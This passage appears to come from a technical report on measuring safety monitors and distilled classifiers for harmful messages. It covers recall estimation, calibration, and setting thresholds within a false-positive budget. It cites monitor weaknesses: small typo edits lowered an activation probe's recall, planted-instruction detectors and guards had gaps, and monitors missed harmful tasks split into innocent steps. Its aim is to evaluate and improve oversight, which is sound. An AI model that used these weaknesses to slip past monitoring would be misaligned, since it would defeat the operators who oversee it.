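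Suppose the student and teacher both catch the same 80 harmful messages, and the teacher also flags half of the student's 10,000 false alarms. The teacher then flags 5,080 of the messages that the student flags. With an FPR of 0.1%, the formula subtracts only about ten false alarms from that group and counts the rest as real harm. It gives estimates of 5,640 harms caught and −5,540 missed. The total of 100 is correct, but the estimated recall is 5,640%. A tester would easily notice that error. But if the student shared 20 of the teacher's false alarms instead of the ten expected by chance, the corrected recall would be about 100%, and a tester might believe it.

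Shared misses are harder to detect. In the same example, the teacher and the student both pass ten harmful messages. If the tester collects gold labels only for messages that at least one of them flagged, those ten will never be selected, and estimated recall will be 80 out of 90, or 89%, when true recall is 80%. Neither correction can fix this, since both rely on the gold labels to find the teacher's misses.

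Shared errors can also distort a comparison between two students. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, studied a similar problem with LLM judges marking two models' answers to exam questions. On biology questions, one judge's recall minus its FPR was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. Using one set of error rates for both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. The Rogan–Gladen formula divides by recall minus FPR, so it magnifies any mismatch more when the judge is less reliable.

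Fiedler recommends measuring the judge's error rates separately for each model before relying on a corrected comparison. For distilled classifiers, the equivalent is to measure the teacher's error rates separately on the messages each student flags and on those it passes. For the passed messages, this requires finding enough real harms among millions of low-scoring messages to estimate what share of those harms the teacher catches.

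## Whether the scores can be read as probabilities

A distilled classifier normally outputs a score between 0 and 1, which can be accurate as a probability on a benchmark but far too high in deployment. On the service with 10 million messages a day, 100 of them harmful, a message that scores 0.99 could have closer to a 0.1% chance of being harmful, even if 99% of messages with that score were harmful on the benchmark.

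Score calibration is the match between a score read as a probability and the observed frequency of harm. A monitor is perfectly calibrated if, for every score *s* it gives,

$$P(Y=1\mid s)=s.$$

Of the messages it scores at 0.2, for example, 20% are harmful.

### Measuring calibration

Testers check calibration by sorting labelled messages into bins by score. A reliability diagram plots each bin's average score on the horizontal axis and the share of its messages that are harmful on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated monitor's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it mean the scores are too high.

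The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the points and the diagonal, weighted by the number of messages in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m}\frac{n_m}{N}\,\big|\bar y_m-\bar s_m\big|,$$

where bin *m* holds *n_m* of the *N* messages, *ȳ_m* is the share of them that are harmful and *s̄_m* is their average score. The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between score and outcome:

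$$\text{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-y_i)^2.$$

Many studies of guard models use a version of expected calibration error (ECE) based on the model's confidence in its verdict. A message scored 0.02 counts as a "safe" verdict with 98% confidence, and the tester compares such confidence levels with how often the verdicts are correct.

### Why a low average error means little for rare harms

A monitor that gives every message a score of 0.00001 is perfectly calibrated on the example traffic, because one message in 100,000 is harmful. But it is useless, because it ranks no message above any other. A monitor that gives every harmful message 0.6 and every harmless one 0.4 is badly calibrated but still useful, because a threshold of 0.5 separates the two classes perfectly.

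Suppose the monitor that flags 10,080 messages, 80 of them harmful, gives every flagged message a score of 0.99 and every other message 0.000002, which is the true rate of harm among the unflagged messages. Its high scores are about 125 times too high, but its ECE is only 0.1% because flagged messages make up 0.1% of the traffic. The table compares this monitor with the useless monitor and with a corrected version that gives flagged messages their true rate, 0.8%. Log loss, also called negative log-likelihood, is the sum over all messages of −log of the probability the monitor gave to the correct label.

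| Monitor | ECE | Squared error, day's total | Log loss, day's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same score for every message | 0 | 100.0 | 1,251 |
| 0.99 for flagged messages | 0.1% | 9,821 | 46,335 |
| 0.8% for flagged messages | 0 | 99.4 | 749 |

Dividing the squared error by 10 million gives the Brier score. By that measure, the corrected monitor, which finds 80 of the 100 harmful messages, is only 0.6% better than one that finds none. ECE can't distinguish them. Log loss separates them more clearly, with a 40% improvement, but it becomes infinite if a single harmful message has a score of exactly zero.

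It is more useful to report calibration within the high-score range, with counts and intervals. Suppose another monitor also flags 10,080 messages, using a threshold of 0.5, and reviewers label them all:

| Score | Messages | Harmful | Share harmful | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 7,000 | 7 | 0.1% | 0.05% to 0.2% |
| 0.9 to 0.99 | 2,500 | 15 | 0.6% | 0.4% to 1.0% |
| 0.99 to 0.999 | 500 | 28 | 5.6% | 3.9% to 8.0% |
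| Above 0.999 | 80 | 30 | 37.5% | 28% to 48% |

The scores are far too high to be read as probabilities, but the table shows how likely harm is in each score range. The usual ten equal bins would merge the last three rows and hide the difference between a 0.6% and a 37.5% chance of harm. The table requires no extra review if reviewers already read every flagged message. It doesn't cover the low scores, where checking calibration requires finding the few harms the monitor missed.

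Measured calibration, like measured recall, depends on the labels. A student that gives 0.99 to each of the teacher's 10,090 flags looks almost perfectly calibrated against the teacher's labels, although only 90 of those messages are harmful. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) has this limitation. It finds that activation probes consistently underestimate the stakes of a conversation, but it compares their scores with GPT-4o's judgements, which may themselves be wrong.

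### Correcting for the base rate

Benchmarks often contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless cases, so a score that is accurate on a benchmark will be much too high on real traffic. Let *f*₁(*s*) be how often harmful messages receive the score *s*, and *f*₀(*s*) how often harmless ones do. With base rate π, Bayes' rule gives the odds of harm:

$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid s)}{P(Y=0\mid s)}=\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\cdot\frac{f_1(s)}{f_0(s)}.$$

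Only the first factor depends on the base rate. If a classifier is calibrated at base rate π₀ and the traffic has base rate π₁, the corrected probability *p* therefore satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}.$$

When half the examples in the data are harmful, the odds π₀/(1 − π₀) are 1. A score of 0.99 then means odds of 99 to 1. Multiplying these by the odds of harm in the traffic, 0.00001, gives odds of 0.00099, or a probability of about 0.1%.

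| Score calibrated on half-harmful data | Chance of harm on the example traffic |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009% |
| 0.99 | 0.1% |
| 0.999 | 1% |
| 0.9999 | 9% |
| 0.99999 | 50% |

*Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard model, LLaDA-Guard, that estimates the ratio *f*₁/*f*₀ directly. It masks parts of a message and measures how well a language model can restore them when given the label "unsafe", and again when given the label "safe". It then converts the log of the ratio into a probability, assuming that both classes are equally common. To get the right probability for the example traffic, an operator would first have to subtract about 11.5 from the log ratio.

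The correction assumes that scores within each class keep the same distribution when the base rate changes, which is doubtful for safety data. Benchmark designers often pick harmless prompts that look dangerous. If ordinary harmless messages score 0.99 only a tenth as often as those prompts do, the true chance of harm at that score is 1%, ten times the corrected figure. The harmful class can change too. In Karne's tests, guards flagged far fewer harmful requests when the wording was indirect than when it was blunt, so a correction based on blunt requests would be wrong for traffic with many indirect ones.

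A small benchmark can't verify the extreme scores either. For a score range to mean a 50% chance of harm on this traffic, harmless messages must fall in it at 1/100,000 the rate of harmful ones. If 30% of harmful messages fall in the range, only three in a million harmless messages should, and a test set of a few thousand harmless prompts would probably contain none of these.

Class weighting during training distorts scores in a similar way. If the loss counts each positive example *w* times, the score that minimises it has odds *w* times too high. In the distillation study by da Cruz Filho and colleagues, the weight for self-harm would have been about 9 by their formula, so a self-harm score of 0.5 should correspond to a probability of about 10% on the training data. More common categories had smaller weights, so a score of 0.5 corresponds to a different probability in each category, even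 before the classifier is used on live traffic.

### Temperature scaling

The standard remedy for overconfident scores is temperature scaling, which divides the finished classifier's logit *z* by a temperature *T*, as distillation does during training:

$$s_T=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z/T}}.$$

With *T* = 2, for example, a score of 0.99 becomes 0.91. The tester chooses the *T* that gives the lowest log loss on a labelled validation set.

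Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same positive number, so the scores stay in the same order. Any threshold on the old scores therefore has an equivalent on the new ones that flags exactly the same messages. Scaling can make the scores easier to interpret, but it doesn't change AUROC or recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

Temperature scaling can't correct for the base rate either. A score above 0.5 stays above 0.5 at any temperature, so 0.99 can't become 0.001. That correction requires adding a constant to the logit, which also preserves the order of the scores. Using a different temperature or constant for each harm category can change the order of messages from different categories, which can change recall when all categories share one threshold.

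### How a student inherits overconfidence

Suppose a teacher gives a probability of 0.99 to a large group of similar messages, but only 80% of them are harmful. A student trained on soft labels minimises its loss by giving them 0.99 as well. Hard labels can be worse, because if the teacher flags every message in the group, every label is 1 and training pushes the student's scores towards 1. The scores become less extreme only if the teacher's verdicts vary within the group, and then the scores reflect how often the teacher flags such messages rather than how often the messages are harmful.

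Including correct labels in the loss reduces overconfidence. In the combined loss that Lee and colleagues used for HarmAug, the best score for the group is (1 − λ) times the teacher's probability plus λ times the share that the dataset labels harmful. With λ = 0.5 and correct labels, this score is 0.895, which removes about half of the overconfidence. A real student's scores may differ from these ideal values because its capacity is limited or training stops early.

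Some teachers give scores so close to zero or one that their soft labels would contain little more information than their hard labels. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) examined a guard model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and 99.8% of its scores were essentially zero or one. At an FPR of 1%, the guard kept only about a tenth of its recall, because a threshold can't separate messages that have the same score. Na did not distill this guard, but a student trained on its scores would learn little about which flagged messages are most dangerous.

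### The 2024 study of guard models

*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks and found that most were overconfident. The models, which included three generations of Llama Guard, are now old, but later work still cites the results. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) for prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest for responses, at 11.4%. On prompts written to get past a model's safeguards, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%.

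Liu and colleagues tried three remedies that don't require retraining. For temperature scaling, they fitted a temperature on one small benchmark and applied it to all the others. Contextual calibration measures the guard's bias towards "safe" or "unsafe" on a blank message and removes that bias from its other verdicts. Batch calibration estimates the bias from the guard's average output on a set of unlabelled messages. The table gives the average ECE for two of the guards.

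| Guard and task | Original | Temperature scaling | Contextual calibration | Batch calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, prompts | 16.1% | 16.1% | 15.4% | 21.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, responses | 24.0% | 22.0% | 30.6% | 23.7% |
| WildGuard, prompts | 14.4% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 21.3% |
| WildGuard, responses | 18.8% | 18.3% | 20.8% | 18.6% |

None of the remedies worked consistently. Temperature scaling did better when the validation data resembled the test data. On prompts from one benchmark, a temperature fitted to 100 similar examples cut Llama Guard 3's ECE from 20.5% to 16.4%, while one fitted to the other benchmark cut it only to 20.4%.

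These averages depend heavily on the share of harmful cases in each benchmark, which ranged from 13% to 100%. Contextual calibration cut WildGuard's ECE to 0.2% or less on two benchmarks that contain only harmful prompts, but raised it from 33.8% to 58.7% on one where most prompts are harmless. The method made the guard more likely to answer "unsafe", which lowers ECE when every prompt is harmful. A low ECE on a harmful-only benchmark is therefore not evidence that a guard is calibrated on ordinary traffic.

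Batch calibration is especially unsuitable for rare harms. On the example traffic, a good guard's average output is almost entirely "safe" because almost every message is. Batch calibration would treat this as bias and raise the scores, whereas the base-rate correction would lower them. For a yes-or-no verdict, both batch calibration and contextual calibration add a constant to the logit, so neither would change recall at a fixed FPR.

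### Newer tests

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, July 2026) put seven safety benchmarks into a common format, with about 200 items from each, half of them harmful. Of the five general-purpose LLMs Hu ranked, OLMo-2-7B had the lowest ECE, 12.7%, but it missed 54% of the harmful items. Its ECE was 6.3% on harmless items and 31.0% on harmful ones. Llama-3.1-8B showed the reverse pattern, with an ECE of 3.0% on harmful items and 73.0% on harmless ones, because it wrongly flagged 85% of the harmless items.

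Even with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, the average hid OLMo's failure to detect harm. If only one item in 100,000 were harmful, the 31.0% would hardly affect the average, so the ECE would be close to 6.3%.

Temperature scaling worked much better in Hu's study than in the study by Liu and colleagues. Hu fitted a temperature to half the items, tested it on the other half, and repeated this over 20 random splits. The best temperatures were between 2.7 and 9.0, and ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. The fitting and test items came from the same benchmarks, which probably explains much of the improvement. Scaling didn't change any verdicts, so OLMo still missed 54% of the harmful items.

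Hu also tested four dedicated guards. Their ECE averaged 13% on benchmarks with no known overlap with their training data, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose models. But ShieldGemma, whose policy covers only four kinds of harm, missed half of the harmful items, and Llama Guard 3 missed about a third.

Other recent guards have lower calibration errors. Na's own model, ResponseGuard, which gives a score without writing out its reasoning, had an ECE of 4.3%, and temperature scaling reduced it to 1.5%. LLaDA-Guard had an average ECE of 8.75%, compared with 13.84% for Qwen3Guard, but Qwen3Guard was slightly better at ranking, with an average area under the precision-recall curve of 94.1% compared with 92.7%. Lek and colleagues also report how often each guard is wrong with more than 90% confidence. This is closer to what an operator needs, and a version that counted only high scores on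 harmless traffic would be closer still. All these figures come from benchmarks where harm is common.

Karne cites Liu and colleagues and *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) as evidence that monitor scores are poorly calibrated when the data changes. But the main results of *Latent Undertow* concern ranking rather than calibration. The team trained an activation probe to detect malicious prompts, then made about three small edits to each test prompt, such as typos and changed punctuation. Recall at a 1% FPR fell from 97.4% to 85.4%, while AUROC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

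Neither resetting the threshold nor temperature scaling could recover the lost recall, since both leave the order of the scores unchanged. The original probe used the model's internal state at the end of the user's message, close to some of the edits. When David and colleagues added a fixed passage of about 30 tokens after the message and retrained the probe on the state at the end of that passage, the same edits reduced its recall by only 0.6 percentage points. A distilled text classifier doesn't use these internal states, so typos may affect it quite differently.

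### When probabilities are needed

An operator needs calibrated probabilities to weigh the cost of missing a harmful message against the cost of a false alarm. If a miss costs λ times as much as a false alarm, flagging a message is worthwhile when λ*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or

$$p>\frac{1}{1+\lambda}.$$

If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the operator should flag messages with more than a 0.1% chance of harm. On the example traffic, that chance corresponds to a score of about 0.99 from a classifier calibrated on data in which half the messages are harmful. An operator who skipped the base-rate correction would flag everything with a score above 0.001, including messages whose true chance of harm is about one in 100 million.

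Hu's comparison of weighted errors shows how much the base rate matters. When 1% of items were harmful, OLMo had the lowest weighted error of the general-purpose models, whether a miss counted the same as a false alarm, five times as much or ten times as much. But flagging nothing would have had a lower weighted error in all three cases, because OLMo wrongly flags about 10% of harmless items. At a base rate of 0.001%, a miss would have to count about 21,000 times as much as a false alarm for OLMo, with its verdicts unchanged, to do better than flagging nothing.

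Comparing messages across categories also requires probabilities. A reviewer choosing between a harassment message scored 0.9 and a biological-weapons message scored 0.3 needs to know how likely each is to be harmful, as well as how severe the harm would be. Class weights and different base rates can make the raw scores misleading. Probabilities are also needed to estimate the number of harmful messages in a day by adding up scores. The monitor that gives 0.99 to all 10,080 flagged messages would lead to an estimate of almost 10,000, when the true number is 100.

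A good ranking is enough when the operator only needs to choose which messages to flag within a single category. Reviewers who can read 1,000 messages a day can take the 1,000 with the highest scores, even if those scores are not accurate probabilities. An operator can also set a threshold for a chosen FPR using only the scores of harmless messages, which makes ranking more practical than calibration for the rarest harms. If five messages a day concern biological weapons, even a month of perfect detection would provide only 150 harmful cases for calibration. A separate review queue for that category would avoid having to compare its scores with those for harassment.

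## Setting a threshold within a false-positive budget

Reviewers can only pick out the day's 1,000 highest-scoring messages once the day is over. A monitor that blocks or escalates messages as they arrive needs a threshold set in advance. Operators usually choose it by deciding how many false alarms they can tolerate.

### From review capacity to a false-positive rate

If reviewers on the example service can handle 1,000 false alarms a day, the highest FPR they can accept is 1,000 out of 9,999,900 harmless messages, or 0.01%. At that rate, even a monitor that caught all 100 harmful messages would have a precision of 9%.

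A monitor with a true FPR of exactly 0.01% would exceed 1,000 false alarms on about half of all days. If false alarms are independent, the daily total has a standard deviation of about 32, so aiming for an average of 950 would keep it within 1,000 on about 95% of days. Separate classifiers for different harms have to share the budget. If five classifiers split it equally, each can raise 200 false alarms a day, an FPR of 0.002%.

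Write *R*(*t*) for recall at threshold *t*, *F*(*t*) for the FPR and α for the limit. The operator's problem is

$$\max_t\; R(t)\quad\text{subject to}\quad F(t)\le\alpha.$$

Lowering the threshold never reduces recall or the false-positive rate, so the lowest threshold that keeps the false-positive rate within the limit gives the highest recall. Finding this threshold doesn't require harmful examples or calibrated probabilities, unlike choosing one by weighing false positives against missed harms.

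*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) also evaluates monitors of AI agents by recall at a fixed FPR instead of F1, which depends on the base rate. Its FPR limit is 10%, 1,000 times looser than the one in the example.

### The quantile rule

To set the threshold, the tester scores a sample of harmless messages and picks the score that a share α of them exceed, where α is the false-positive limit. This is the empirical 1 − α quantile of the scores. With a million harmless messages and a limit of 0.01%, the threshold is the 101st-highest score, because exactly 100 messages score above it.

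Karne used this rule to set the 1% thresholds described earlier. The calibration sample left out messages longer than 512 tokens, so it can't show how often these thresholds would flag harmless messages above that length.

The sample must not include messages the student trained on. A student tends to give those lower scores than new harmless messages, which would make the threshold too low.

The rule also needs scores fine enough to separate the most suspicious messages. Suppose a monitor rates messages from 1 to 10 and gives 5,000 harmless messages a day the top score. The operator can flag all 5,000 or none, so no threshold produces 1,000 false alarms. Using the student's logits may help if the ties come from rounding probabilities very close to 1.

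### Why the true rate can overshoot

The quantile rule fixes the FPR on the sample, not on the traffic. If the sample happens to contain too few high-scoring harmless messages, the threshold will be too low.

In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) simulated this with 1,000 datasets, each containing 1,000 cases, about half of them negative. They used the quantile rule to set a threshold on each dataset with a limit of 5%. About half of the thresholds had a true FPR above 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the rate over several parts of the data, did no better.

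Stricter limits make the relative error larger because the threshold depends on fewer scores. *FARE* (2026), a study of how to check which image generator a service is actually using, reports that with 10,000 calibration cases and a limit of 0.5%, the true rate falls between 0.37% and 0.65% in 95% of samples. With a limit of 0.1%, the range is 0.048% to 0.171%. The same formula gives 0.0003% to 0.037% for a limit of 0.01%. On the example service, a threshold meant to produce 1,000 false alarms a day could therefore produce between 25 and 3,700.

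### A threshold with a confidence level

A tester can allow for this uncertainty by choosing a slightly higher threshold. How much higher depends only on the number of calibration messages, not on how the scores are distributed.

For any harmless message, *F* evaluated at its score is the share of all harmless messages that score higher. If the scores have no ties, this share is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, since 1% of harmless messages have less than 1% of the others above them, 2% have less than 2%, and so on. Let *T_r* be the *r*-th highest of *m* independent calibration scores. Then *F*(*T_r*) is the *r*-th smallest of *m* uniform random numbers, which follows a known distribution:

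$$F(T_r)\sim\text{Beta}(r,\;m-r+1),\qquad \mathbb{E}[F(T_r)]=\frac{r}{m+1}.$$

A threshold at *T_r* breaks the limit only when fewer than *r* of the calibration messages come from the highest-scoring share α of all harmless messages. Each message has probability α of coming from that share, so

$$P\big(F(T_r)>\alpha\big)=\sum_{j=0}^{r-1}\binom{m}{j}\alpha^j(1-\alpha)^{m-j}.$$

The tester picks the largest *r* for which this probability is at most 5% and flags only messages that score strictly above *T_r*. The true FPR is then within the limit with at least 95% confidence. Tied scores can only lower the chance of exceeding the limit. Tong and colleagues proposed the method for any classifier that produces a score, and in their simulation it kept the true FPR below 5% at least 95% of the time.

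The strictest threshold the sample can provide is its highest score, where *r* = 1. The probability of breaking the limit is then (1 − α)^*m*, which gives a minimum sample size:

$$m\ge\frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}.$$

| FPR limit | Minimum independent harmless cases | False alarms a day at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 500,000 |
| 1% | 299 | 100,000 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 1,000 |

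The first two sample sizes also appeared in the recall calculation, where 59 catches out of 59 supported a claim of 95% recall. Both calculations give the number of cases needed for an event of a given frequency to be very likely to show up.

With too few cases, no threshold taken from the sample can show with the required confidence that the false-positive rate is within the limit. *Distribution-free false-alarm calibration and chance-corrected spatial evaluation for industrial anomaly detection* (2026) gives an example with 150 defect-free items. That sample is large enough for a limit of 2%, but for a limit of 1%, even setting the threshold at the highest score gives only 78% confidence that the limit is met.

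The minimum sample is also wasteful. With 29,956 messages, the threshold has to be the highest harmless score in the sample, and the true FPR averages about a third of the limit. More messages let the operator use more of the budget:

| Harmless messages in the sample | Rank of the threshold score | Average false alarms a day |
|---|---|---|
| 29,956 | 1st | 334 |
| 100,000 | 5th | 500 |
| 1,000,000 | 84th | 840 |

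A larger sample therefore allows a lower threshold and usually higher recall with the same student. Scoring a million messages with a small classifier takes little compute, so there is little reason to use only the minimum sample size.

Some other statistical bounds are too loose for this purpose. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) sets a threshold using a bound that holds for every possible threshold at once. For *m* messages, the bound's margin of error at 95% confidence is √(log 40 / 2*m*). With 29,956 messages, the margin is 0.78 percentage points, 78 times the budget. Reducing it to 0.01 percentage points would take about 184 million messages.

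### Unlabelled harms in the harmless sample

A million messages are too many to check by hand, so a sample taken straight from the example traffic will contain about ten harmful ones. A good student gives most of these high scores, which pushes the threshold up. The higher threshold brings the FPR below the limit and loses some recall.

The size of the effect depends on how the base rate compares with the FPR limit. At a limit of 0.01%, a threshold set on unlabelled traffic would flag about 1,000 messages a day. If 80 of them were harmful, 920 would be false alarms, slightly below the budget of 1,000. At a limit of 0.001%, the threshold would flag 100 messages a day. If 70 of them were harmful, only 30 would be false alarms, less than a third of the budget.

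*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) measured the effect on six image datasets. The task was to spot images from a different dataset, with a false-positive limit of 1%.

| Outliers in the calibration set | True FPR, no cleaning | True FPR, top scores deleted | True FPR, outliers among 50 labelled top scores deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
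| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% |

The detector would have caught almost twice as many outliers with a clean set as it did with 5% contamination. Deleting the highest scores on the assumption that they are outliers also removes genuine high-scoring negatives, and this raised the true FPR to as much as 3.6 times the limit. Labelling the 50 highest scores and deleting only the confirmed outliers recovered most of the lost detections. Labelling 50 random cases instead was useless, because 50 cases are too few to set a threshold for a 1% limit.

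On the example service, experts could read the 100 highest-scoring messages in a sample of a million and remove the harmful ones. Missing a harmful message would leave the threshold a little too high. Mistakenly removing a borderline harmless message would be more serious, because it would lower the threshold and could push the FPR over the limit.

Thresholds chosen to keep the false-positive rate (FPR) within budget at a given confidence level also become too strict when some positives are mislabelled as negatives. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) shows this in a simulated example where 15% of the cases labelled negative are really positive, and positives score two standard deviations higher on average. A threshold meant for an FPR of 5% then has a true FPR of about 0.6%. It catches 30% of the positives, compared with 64% for a threshold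 set on correctly labelled data.

Yao and colleagues correct for this using an estimate of how contaminated the sample is. The estimate has to err on the low side, because even an unbiased estimate is sometimes too high, which lets the FPR exceed the limit too often. An operator who isn't sure of the base rate should therefore correct for the smallest plausible number of harmful messages, or make no correction.

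### Messages, conversations and users

An FPR also needs a unit. If a monitor flags 5% of harmless messages and the alarms are independent, the share of harmless ten-message conversations with at least one alarm is

$$1-(1-0.05)^{10}=40.1\%.$$

If a monitor has a 5% chance of a false alarm on each harmless message, and the alarms are independent, 64.2% of harmless 20-message conversations will have at least one. In practice, false alarms are rarely independent, because a conversation about crime fiction may trigger one at every turn. Without knowing how the alarms cluster, the tester can say only that the rate for ten-message conversations is between 5% and 50%.

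Clustering of false alarms can help if reviewers read whole conversations. Suppose the service's 10 million messages form a million conversations of ten messages each. At an FPR of 0.01% per message, reviewers would read nearly 1,000 harmless conversations a day if false alarms were independent. If false alarms always came ten to a conversation, reviewers would read only 100, and the operator could lower the threshold and stay within the review budget.

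To set a threshold for conversations, the tester takes the highest score in each harmless conversation and applies the same method to those maxima. A limit of 1,000 conversations a day out of a million is 0.1%, so the tester needs at least 2,995 independent conversations. The 29,950 messages in them don't count as independent cases.

When an operator makes decisions about users, false positives add up across all of a person's messages. At an FPR of 0.01% per message, a harmless person who sends 20 messages a day has about a 52% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. An operator that bans people after a single flag would therefore need a far stricter limit on the FPR than one that only sends flagged messages to reviewers.

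The unit also affects what counts as a detection. Pramod and colleagues count any flag on a harmless agent session as a false alarm. On a harmful session, they count a detection only if the monitor's first flag comes between the agent's first harmful commitment and the completion of the attack. Without this rule, a monitor that raises a false alarm at the start of a session gets credit for detecting harm that comes much later. All the monitors they tested did poorly on this measure when users split a harmful task into innocent-looking steps.

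An average FPR can also hide a much higher rate for one group of users, so a service whose overall FPR is within budget could still be nearly unusable for research chemists. The classifiers in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general exam benchmark, but 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Larger classifiers had lower rates.

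### Gao's four tests

Gao applied the certified method to monitors for language models and AI agents, with limits of 5% and 10% and 95% confidence. The monitors were activation probes, text-based monitors and combinations of the two. None were distilled classifiers, but the method uses only the scores. Gao set a minimum recall of 80% at both limits before looking at performance at the chosen thresholds.

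The four tests covered different predictions:

- whether a user's input concerned a high-stakes situation
- whether a small Llama model would refuse a request
- whether an agent would follow an instruction planted in a tool's output
- whether a web agent would fail at its task

The table shows the combined monitor for each test. For planted instructions, it also shows a probe that averages activations over the whole request. "Negative cases" are those where the predicted event did not happen.

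| Prediction | Negative cases for calibration | AUROC | 5% limit: actual FPR | 5% limit: recall | 10% limit: actual FPR | 10% limit: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes input | 69 | 0.957 | 0.7% | 64.2% | 2.3% | 74.2% |
| Refusal | 372 | 0.935 | 2.4% | 71.9% | 9.1% | 78.2% |
| Planted instruction, combined monitor | 100 | 0.799 | 0% | 2.6% | 20.0% | 57.9% |
| Planted instruction, averaging probe | 100 | 0.922 (per attempt) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 10.5% |
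| Web task failure | 23 | 0.871 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

None of the monitors reached 80% recall at both the 5% and 10% false-positive limits, but they failed for different reasons. The web-agent test had only 23 independent negative cases for calibration, but a 10% limit needs 29 and a 5% limit needs 59, so Gao set no threshold. Software that uses an infinite threshold in this situation would report a false-positive rate of zero, which could be mistaken for success.

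For high-stakes inputs and refusals, the thresholds were valid and the actual FPR stayed within both limits, but the scores of positive and negative cases overlapped too much for higher recall. Small samples limited recall further. With 69 negative cases, the threshold for the 5% limit had to be the highest negative score, and the monitor used only a small part of its false-positive budget. Adding activations to the text-based monitor still raised recall at the 5% limit from 37.8% to 64.2% for high-stakes inputs and from 61.3% to 71.9% for refusals.

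The test of planted instructions had enough calibration cases, but the thresholds did not hold on new cases. With the FPR limit set at 10%, the probe that read only the final position had an actual FPR of 18.7% (14 of 75 negative cases), and the text-based and combined monitors each had 20.0%. If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, a result at least as bad as the probe's would happen only 0.17% of the time, so the two sets of tasks must have differed in some way that affected the scores.

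The averaging probe, which had a high AUROC but no detections at the 5% limit, caught 4 of the 38 positive cases at the 10% limit. Part of the problem is that each case contained ten attempts. When Gao recalculated the results with one attempt per case, the text-based monitor caught 5 of 14 positive cases at the 5% limit, compared with 2 of 38 with ten attempts per case. These counts are too small to estimate either recall precisely, but they show how much the number of attempts per case can matter.

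At the 5% limit, every correct detection and both of the text-based monitor's false alarms came from tasks in the messaging app Slack. That monitor's FPR was 2.7% overall but 14.3% on Slack tasks.

In the refusal test, Gao also tried training a monitor specifically to do well at FPRs below 10%. This lowered AUROC from 0.934 to 0.918 but raised recall at the 10% limit from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. A similar attempt aimed at the 5% limit reduced recall from 71.9% to 57.4%. Gao had already seen the test results by then, so the improvement is only weak evidence that training for a particular budget can work.

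### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control offers a weaker guarantee that needs less data. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for any error measure that only rises or only falls as the threshold moves. For false alarms, let *k*(*t*) be the number of the *n* harmless calibration messages that score above *t*. The rule picks the lowest threshold for which

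$$\frac{k(t)+1}{n+1}\le\alpha.$$

Adding 1 counts the next harmless message as a false alarm before it arrives. If the order in which messages arrive carries no information (statisticians call such data exchangeable), the new message is equally likely to have any of the *n* + 1 ranks when it is ranked by score with the *n* calibration messages. It scores above the threshold only if it ranks in the top *k* + 1, which has a probability of at most (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 1).

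At a limit of 0.01%, the rule needs only 9,999 harmless messages, compared with 29,956 for 95% confidence. But it keeps the FPR within the limit only on average over the calibration samples the tester might have drawn. With 9,999 messages, the threshold is the highest score in the sample, and the true FPR has a 37% chance of exceeding the limit. With a million messages, the threshold is the 100th-highest score, and the chance is close to 50%.

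An average guarantee may be enough for a company that sets hundreds of thresholds and cares about the total number of false alarms. An operator with one monitor and one review team sets only one threshold, so a confidence level is more useful.

The error must move in only one direction as the threshold rises, which rules out some natural goals. Raising a threshold usually increases precision, but it can lower it by removing a larger share of the correct flags than of the false ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the rule can fail badly for measures that move both ways, so an operator can't simply replace the FPR with the share of flags that are wrong.

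### Monitoring text as a model writes it

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies conformal risk control to monitors that check a model's output as it is generated. A separate model scores the text at each step, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score crosses a fixed threshold. Each output or conversation counts as one case, so several alarms on the same harmless text count as one false alarm. The paper also tests a version with a confidence level, similar in purpose to the method of Tong and colleagues.

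The tests compared two simple monitors with e-valuator, a more complicated method that weighs the history of scores at every step. They used wrong answers to mathematics problems and two collections of harmful conversations. Both simple monitors kept false alarms within the set limits, while one version of e-valuator exceeded the 5% and 10% limits on one model's mathematics answers. The simple monitors also tended to raise the alarm earlier.

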